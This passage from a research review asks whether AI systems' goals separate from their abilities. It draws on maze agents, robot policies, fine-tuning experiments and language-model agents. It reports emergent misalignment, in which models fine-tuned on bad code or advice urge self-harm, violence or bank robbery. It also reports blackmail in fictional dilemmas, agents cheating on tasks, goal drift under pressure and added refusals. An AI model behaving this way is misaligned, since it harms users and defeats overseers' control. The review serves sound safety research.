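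Brown and Young (2026) offer better evidence that these agents aren't merely failing in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. For 96 of the agents, they then changed the object and continued training. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They used the results from three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. For the remaining pairs, the scores predicted which object the agent would reach first more often with about 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

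An agent that had broken down would not rank objects so consistently. People with ventromedial damage had partly lost this kind of consistency. Even after 3 million steps of training on a second object, the agents still tended to favour features of the first. Shape usually influenced them more than colour. But in Langosco's mazes, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so which feature matters more depends on the set-up.

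However, a network could also rank objects consistently just by reacting strongly to crosses and weakly to rings, without representing any outcome it was trying to bring about. Whether an agent represents an outcome hardly matters for predicting which object it will reach, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether the agent will find a new way to the object when someone blocks the usual one.

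Goals and skill do not separate neatly even when an agent explicitly chooses its own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction a sensible way to describe behaviour, but points out that an agent needs to know what it can reach, and how, before it can reject a bad target. Better judgment about what is feasible therefore improves both its goals and its skill.

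### Moving the cheese inside a network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internal workings of one of Langosco's mouse networks. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, so even a network used as a standard example of a wrong goal often pursued the right one. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes diverged, predicted the mouse's choice with 82% accuracy. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal and that which one it pursues depends on the situation.

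About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in those channels with the numbers the same channels had in another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese.

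Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. But the average probability of each correct step towards a chosen square was only 0.65 when the researchers changed one number, and 0.70 when they changed all 11 channels. At 0.65 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route exactly only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive by a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers had not found. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were especially hard to target.

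The mouse could still find its way through the corridors after these edits, which suggests that the network uses the same route-finding for different targets. But the edits may have changed what the network registers about the maze, such as where the cheese is, without changing what it pursues. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. This made the mouse seek cheese much less, often as if it couldn't see the cheese, while adding the difference had no effect.

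They also found an edit that drew the mouse towards the top right corner, and both edits worked when applied together. The two targets therefore seem to have partly independent directions within shared layers. This network has no separate goal component that someone could remove and replace.

Researchers can also study a network's goals by examining its plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. A simple classifier could use the network's activity at each square to predict the direction in which the agent would next step onto that square or push a box off it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the network changed these routes when a promising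 one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered this internal plan, the agent carried out the altered version.

So the plans are part of how the network works, not just an observer's description of it. But they all had the same goal, getting boxes onto targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would keep its ability to plan if someone gave it a different goal.

### Robots that reach for the old object

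Robots that take written instructions now show a similar fault. Their models receive camera images and a sentence such as "put the soup in the basket", and output arm movements. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four such models instructions that named an object other than the usual one for the scene. The requested object was visible and within reach. In simulation, the models went for the usual object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the requested one in at most 13%. Two of the models also controlled a real arm, with similar results.

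Robot training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a model can do well by recognizing the scene, just as the coin network did well by running right. Inability probably doesn't explain the failures in the simulated test, since all the objects in it had appeared in training. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) demonstrates intact ability more directly, with a robot that picked up the corn when its task was to move a toy monkey. When a person clicked on the monkey in the camera image and software steered the arm towards it, the robot completed the task without retraining. This is close to the proof of ability that Shah's definition requires.

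The models do respond to language. In simulation, replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered the success of all four. A simple classifier could also identify which object the instruction had named from a model's internal activity. This resembles the patients who could repeat an instruction they weren't following, except that here the researchers had to extract the information. Unlike the patient with the errands, who dropped the task, the robot skilfully completes the wrong one.

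Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, looked for the part of robot models that determines which task a robot performs. In the movement-generating part of the model π0.5, they identified the 20 dimensions out of 1,024 that best distinguished four tasks. These barely overlapped with the dimensions most closely related to moving the arm in particular directions. When they copied the 20 dimensions from one task into another, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth.

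Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that goals and movement are separable, though they acknowledge it doesn't show direct control over the choice of goal. It may not be good evidence of separability either. If those dimensions determined the goal, copying them should have made the robot switch tasks. Replacing any 2% of the activity might have had just as little effect.

They had much more success editing the part of each model that processes language. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added the difference in activity that the real instruction would have made. A single averaged direction was enough for π0.5, while the other models in the table received a separate adjustment for each word position.

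| Model | Filler only | Filler plus goal edit | Filler plus random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 0% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

The figures measure how often the robot completed the chosen task. OpenVLA-OFT, the one model that did not respond, runs images and words through a single stack of layers, so how well goals separate from movement seems to depend partly on the model's architecture. However, the researchers computed each edit from runs in the same scene with the real instruction, and they didn't test it against a competing instruction. Jiang's robots failed when the instruction pointed to one object and the familiar scene to another. If an edit made the robot go for the instructed object in that situation, it would be much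 stronger evidence that researchers had found what selects the goal.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the model itself uses the concept in question. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that for 12 of 14 kinds of movement, such as up, down or a turn, holding one internal feature at a high value made the robot move that way on at least 92% of steps. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such an edit shows only that researchers can control the model's behaviour. To show that the model uses the concept in its own computation, they would need further evidence, such as the same edit working in quite different situations.

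The movement part contains a destination as well as skill. When Grant and colleagues copied its activity from one task into another scene, π0.5 followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials, although the effect was much weaker in SmolVLA and GR00T. They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the object's original position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on empty air. The movement part therefore doesn't provide a general grasping skill that could serve whatever goal the language part supplies.

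*NI-ACT* (2026) describes a robot in which the separation is much clearer, because its designers supply the target separately, as a signal decoded from recorded brain activity. The robot approached the right object in all 30 scenes and grasped it in 27, so the three failures were due to a lack of skill. When the researchers swapped in a signal for a different cube, the robot followed it in 13 of 16 scenes and picked up nothing in the other three.

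### A language model's blurred map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked whether a language model that takes a wrong turn has stopped pursuing its goal or is still pursuing it but navigating badly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls.

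Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better classifier identified roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls. The researchers then checked the model's bad moves against this reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. A model that makes such a move may still be heading for its goal, but with poor information.

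Some of these matches must be luck, since only four moves are possible and often two of them lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, so the classifier had missed something that the model was using. Still, this method separates lost goals from lost skill better than counting failures does, because it compares each move with the grid the model appears to have represented.

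Arghal and colleagues could also decode part of the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about its move but before it answered, a classifier predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, they could predict all of the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. In preliminary experiments, editing the model changed its moves only when the researchers edited all the layers at once. Editing single layers at the positions the classifiers had read had no effect. It is therefore unclear whether the decoded map or plan directs the model's moves, whereas in Sokoban altering the plans did change the moves. This experiment supports the claim that the model pursues a goal mainly as a description of its behaviour.

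Keys also distracted the model. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that the instruction to reach the goal didn't always override this association.

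## Whether training can change a language model's values and leave its abilities

Researchers can test separability in a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little more, and seeing what changes. If fine-tuning changes how the model prefers to act while its exam scores stay the same, then values can change without abilities. If the training covers one narrow subject and behaviour also changes in others, researchers can see how far the change in values spreads. "Values" here means goal content as it appears in behaviour, such as whether a model deceives people, cheats or gives harmful advice when it could do otherwise.

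### Bad code and bank robbery

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get quick cash and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley's group named the effect emergent misalignment.

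*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. These controls indicate that the effect is not just damage to the model, and that learning to write flawed code is not enough to cause it. It seems to matter that the model gives the flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

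In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. In each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not when trained on correct ones. A model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when they asked it for ten quick ways to make money.

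Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is a single number, so the model could not have learned malice from the wording of example answers. Wang and colleagues infer that the training drew on something the model already contained.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*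 (2025) adds that fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code returned the insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero.

On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning changes which one it imitates. This would explain why the change is quick, broad and easy to reverse. It would also explain how the model's abilities could remain intact, since it can use the same knowledge of chemistry when imitating a villain or a helpful assistant.

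In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A single villainous character probably doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment, though. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Many pairs of the resulting models had the same score on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but the two models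 in a typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible deterioration. If the same character were behind every answer, the models should have misbehaved in more similar ways.

Emergent misalignment is not inevitable either. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the usual questions across those eight models, although it made them more discriminatory. Wang and colleagues found that training on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

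### Misaligned or just damaged?

A model might give harmful advice because fine-tuning made it worse at answering questions. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following before and after training. They scored misbehaviour only on subjects outside the training data, and divided the change by the largest increase possible for each model. A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, counts as 0.5, because it is half the possible rise from 20% to 100%.

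| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in abilities | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The most useful comparison is between the two Gemma 3 models, whose behaviour deteriorated equally even though one lost almost six points of ability and the other gained slightly. A loss of ability therefore can't explain the deterioration in general, though it may account for part of Ministral's high score.

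The last column is more worrying, because a model that produces nonsense much more often than before has lost some ability, even if its exam results are unchanged. Domingues and colleagues calculated the misbehaviour scores from coherent answers only. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence about its values, because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

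In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The answers contained no harmful content and came in five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst.

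After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct ones a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict causes the misalignment. On this view, training a model to say things it represents as false teaches it to be dishonest in general.

To test the idea, they changed one fact at a time, for example by training the model to say that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They produced the training answers either by telling the model to give false answers and never admit it, or by describing a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the answers. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Models whose internal activity still favoured the truth also tended to be more misaligned. These results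 are good evidence for the explanation but not proof, since the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

For two of the facts, the researchers also tested the models' other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than those of models trained on the true version of the same fact.

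The MMLU result shows that the model still has the knowledge, but not that it will use it in an ordinary conversation. The researchers took the model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and even the models trained on wrong answers had still favoured the truth in their multiple-choice probabilities. The loss appeared in the test that required the model to write something. Following instructions also takes both skill and willingness, so a lower score could mean reduced competence or changed values. With two facts and one training run for each condition, it is hard to conclude more.

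Deliberately changing a model's values seems to reduce its abilities only slightly. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on survey answers to weaken one value at a time. Averaged over ten values, Falcon3 7B's MMLU score fell from 68.1% to 65.9% and Qwen3 8B's from 73.0% to 71.6%. Their scores on arithmetic problems fell by 0.2 and 1.3 points.

So training can change a model's conduct a great deal while reducing its measured ability only slightly. As with Plaut's reading network, this doesn't mean conduct and ability occupy separate parts of the model.

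### Stories about well-behaved machines

If models learn to act like villains from their training text, better text might help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). For one model, they added about 1% synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a risky choice and does the right thing. For another, they added similar documents in which the AI does the wrong thing. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

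On the questions that inspired the documents, the good documents cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and the bad documents raised it to 51%. On textbook questions that no document covered, the good documents cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and the bad ones made no difference. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most four percentage points.

These effects are large, but the starting point was 45% on questions with two options, which is close to chance, so the ordinary model may have had no firm preference for the documents to overcome. The benefit did survive later training in instruction-following and safety. After that training, with a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

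OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same idea on a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Midtraining comes between the original training on text and the later refinement. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice's good documents, another on the same amount of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems, without any safety training that might hide the effects.

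The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents.

- On Tice's own multiple-choice questions, the three copies came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study.
- On five of seven chat tests, the copies with good and bad documents scored about the same. The copy with good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, but the copy with bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy with neither.
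- On tests of agents, such as whether they secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly.

The three copies also did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and programming problems. But the abilities came from the model's entire original training and a long course of reinforcement learning, while the values came from a small batch of fiction, so the comparison is too uneven to show that abilities last while values fade. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. Tice and colleagues had used about 16 times as many.

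Training for ability also changed the models' conduct. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although the rewards were for mathematics, code and reasoning. This training improved these models' behaviour more than training on text about good behaviour did.

Anthropic had more success with documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. The training cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%. They report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. This training may have worked better because many of the documents described the model's own intended character rather than AIs in general.

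The same team also varied how closely the training scenarios resembled the test scenarios. In the test scenarios, an AI could achieve its goal by doing something unethical, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

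A much less similar dataset, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked as well as any. Three million tokens of it matched the result of 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios with explanations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Claude did not rewrite them to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

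Good conduct barely spread to nearly identical cases when the training examples showed only what to do, but it spread to quite different cases when the examples also gave reasons. This complicates any simple claim about how far values generalize.

### Rewarding good conduct in one subject

Emergent misalignment suggests the opposite experiment of training good conduct in one field and looking for it in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran this experiment at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training on standard data only.

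The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

Another version resembles the bad-advice experiments more closely, because the 5% was all conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that were impossible without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On the questions researchers use to test for emergent misalignment, its score rose only from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could be due to chance.

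The improvement came from the rewards rather than the subject matter of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared.

The training improved the model's abilities as well as changing its values. Scores rose significantly on graduate-level science questions, from 71.5% to 76.2%, and on realistic software engineering tasks, from 23.4% to 30.5%. A model that cheats less may solve more problems properly, or careful judgement may help it both avoid cheating and solve problems.

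Some of the improvement came from caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the questions that both models answered. The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. On the 16 tests that used real conversations with users, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. The gain could be smaller because the model didn't recognize these conversations as tests, or because these tests may have left less room to improve.

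Good conduct can therefore spread from one subject to others, as bad conduct does. It is unclear whether it spreads as easily, because the bad-advice studies used a few thousand examples and ordinary fine-tuning, while the health training used a share of a large reinforcement learning run. A well-behaved model also has plenty of room to get worse, but the standard model already scored 94.0% on one set of questions about its goals and preferences, so the health training could add only a few points.

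Some evidence suggests that beneficial training also limits the spread of bad conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, then tested them on the emergent misalignment questions. A model that had received the beneficial training lost 8 points, while one from before reinforcement learning lost 36. They acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

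### Predicting which values will spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that links how often a model misbehaves in the subject it trained on to how often it misbehaves in another. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings. The two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve:

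probit(rate in new subject) ≈ *α* + *β* × probit(rate in training subject)

If *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 31% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, it would give unsafe repair advice about 62% of the time.

Different models mostly fell on the same line for a given pair of subjects. Changing the usual training settings moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line itself. These settings therefore reduced the spread of bad behaviour mainly by making the model learn less of it. Updating only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice but not of flattery. Flattery was about as common in new subjects as in the original one, whichever layers the researchers trained. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for flattery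 (median *R*² 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less reliable for unsafe advice (0.67).

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes its others. They fine-tuned four models on 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, one value at a time, and measured the effect on 66 values in more than 11,000 scenarios where two values conflict. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it acted on the two values was a much better predictor (0.45), but left most of the variation unexplained.

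The low figure for descriptions matters in practice because a developer who changes one value may change several others, and won't be able to tell which from their names. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Training a skill and a value side by side

In all these experiments, researchers train a value and test how far it spreads, but they only check whether existing abilities survive. To find out whether values or abilities generalize further, they would have to teach a model a new value and a new skill in the same way, then test both in the same unfamiliar situations.

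For example, researchers could write 5,000 medical conversations in which the assistant demonstrates a skill, recording evidence in an invented notation, and a value, candour, by volunteering any fact that weakens its own recommendation. The model should start with little of either, because a half-learned behaviour would spread to other settings more easily. The researchers would train both with the same method until each appeared in, say, 90% of new medical conversations. They would then test both in legal advice, and later in long tasks where an agent has to report on its own work.

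If the skill fell to 80% in law and 70% in the agent's reports, while candour fell to 60% in law and 30% in the reports, that would support Soares, at least if "further" means over a wider range of situations. The opposite pattern would support Millidge. One pair of a skill and a value would be weak evidence, since some skills are easier than others and some values are probably closer to what the model already does, so the experiment would need many pairs, with several training runs of each.

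When scoring the results, the researchers would also have to check that the agent knew about a weakness in its work before counting its silence as a failure of candour, since it could not report a weakness it hadn't noticed. Before counting missing notation as a failure of skill, they would have to check that the agent wanted to use the notation, perhaps by asking for it explicitly.

Several of the studies include parts of this design. Domingues and colleagues compared most of their fine-tuned models with controls trained on the same prompts with good answers, and they excluded test questions about the training subject. OpenAI's midtraining study used opposite versions of the same training and tested the models at three distances from the training. Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to a common scale because they borrowed their method from earlier research on accuracy. That research found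 similar straight lines for how well image classifiers and other models perform on unfamiliar data. Researchers could plot a skill and a value this way for the same model and change of subject, then compare how much of each remained after equal success in training.

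## Whether language model agents hold on to their goals

Training can give a model the wrong goal, but an agent can also start a long task with the right goal in its written instructions and stop following it partway through. Researchers call this goal drift. It is the counterpart of failed goal maintenance in patients, except that an agent usually rereads its whole record at every step, including its instructions, so it can't forget its goal in the ordinary sense. Instead, something else in the record comes to influence it more. This is closer to the case of Luria's patient, who said he must raise his hand but did not raise it.

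### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had each of four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the model one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each quarter, the model received new share prices and bought and sold shares. News stories and emails from clients and staff pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never told it to change its own.

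The drift score compares the model's spending under pressure with its spending in a run without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into low-emission shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. A separate score covers shares that the model should have sold but kept.

All four models drifted. Drift was worst when the goal was profit, the emails urged lower emissions and the instructions merely stated the goal. Scores then ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the models that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions reduced drift considerably. Messages caused more drift when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful and harmless than when they made blunt demands. So some of this drift probably came from a conflict between the instructions and the conduct that developers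 had trained into the models, and it doesn't clearly show that the models lost track of their goal.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit first, as a means to cutting emissions later, then detect when the fund had reached a set size and return to the original goal. Capability helped in this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to that goal after as many as 64 quarters of pursuing profit, in runs that passed 100,000 tokens. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and its only error was keeping a few shares it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

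The length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, the models mostly drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the model's own actions with repeated nonsense, drift rose with the number of repetitions. They infer that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the supporting correlations were not significant.

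At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. In goal neglect, by contrast, people can state the rule they are breaking. The temporary goal seems to have replaced the original in GPT-4o mini, so its apparent failure to maintain the goal was partly a change in goal content.

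### Taking over from a weaker model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and clearer instructions. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of the same kind of pressure. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and had a newer model continue from its record.

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been robust on their own, continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a version that began with 32 quarters of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most other models identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

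This comes closer to goal neglect, since the models could state the goal but acted on only part of it. There are other plausible explanations, however. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions stated that its budget included shares the fund already held, so it may have misread the task before. A new manager who finds 30 quarters of consistent decisions might also reasonably assume that somebody approved them. The effect of an inherited record also varied greatly with the setting, and the results were quite different in a simulated emergency department where models had to rank patients in a queue.

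A general tendency to obey the higher authority doesn't explain which models resisted inherited drift. Menon and colleagues tested this tendency by giving models one goal in the developer's instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than every model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most susceptible to inherited drift.

### Working out the right button and pressing another

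Goal drift builds up over many steps, but the knowing-doing gap can appear in a single step, when a model works out or states the right action and then takes a different one.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which each button pays a different average amount and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A good method is to add a bonus to each button's average payout so far, with larger bonuses for less-tried buttons, and press the button with the highest total. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, write out this method, do the calculation and then choose a button.

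The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations, but then pressed it only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). Most of the gap therefore came from its tendency to avoid untried buttons. When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the method it had been failing to follow.

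The model hadn't abandoned its goal of earning money, since pressing a button that had paid well before also serves that goal. But it chose a simple, attractive response over the one it had just worked out, much as people can in the Stroop test. Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning narrows this gap between what a model works out and what it does. Their main evidence is that two smaller Gemma models tried more buttons and lost less money after training.

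### Reasoning helps a model use tools and not refrain from them

If somebody asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, a model should answer the first part from memory and look up the second. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave models 1,076 tasks of this kind. They first asked the model which tools a task required, without letting it start, and then observed which tools it used when free to act.

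They measure the gap as the share of tasks in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that required tools throughout, the gap for Qwen3-235B was 42.6 points in the ordinary version and 2.0 in the version that reasons before acting. Results on the other tasks cast doubt on whether reasoning first fixes the problem. The table shows how often each version judged correctly and, when it did, how often it still acted wrongly.

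| Tasks | Ordinary: judged correctly | Ordinary: then acted wrongly | Reasoning: judged correctly | Reasoning: then acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed throughout | 97% | 45% | 96% | 4% |
| Tools needed for some steps | 4% | 93% | 6% | 65% |
| No tools needed | 8% | 22% | 25% | 81% |

When no tool was necessary, the reasoning version recognized this three times as often but usually called one anyway. Other models also acted against their own correct judgments. GPT-5.5 did so in 57% of the mixed tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models recognize what a task needs but doesn't stop them from making unnecessary tool calls.

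A model that uses whatever tool is available sounds like Lhermitte's patients, who drank from the glass because it was there. The old objection to his test applies here too, because giving a model a search engine may look like a request to search. An unnecessary search is also often harmless, or even prudent.

Whether a tool is necessary depends on the model doing the task, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined necessity separately for each model. They had four small models attempt each problem ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if that model failed at least once. On arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' decisions about calling a calculator were wrong by this standard. Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calls, while Llama-3.2-3B's were mostly failures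 to call the calculator when it was needed.

The standard is strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it does fail and then answers without the calculator, that counts as an error, although the answer will probably be right. A simple classifier could often tell from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In most errors, the activity indicated the need correctly but the model's action didn't match. However, as with the robots that reached for the usual object, the model may not use the information that researchers can extract from it.

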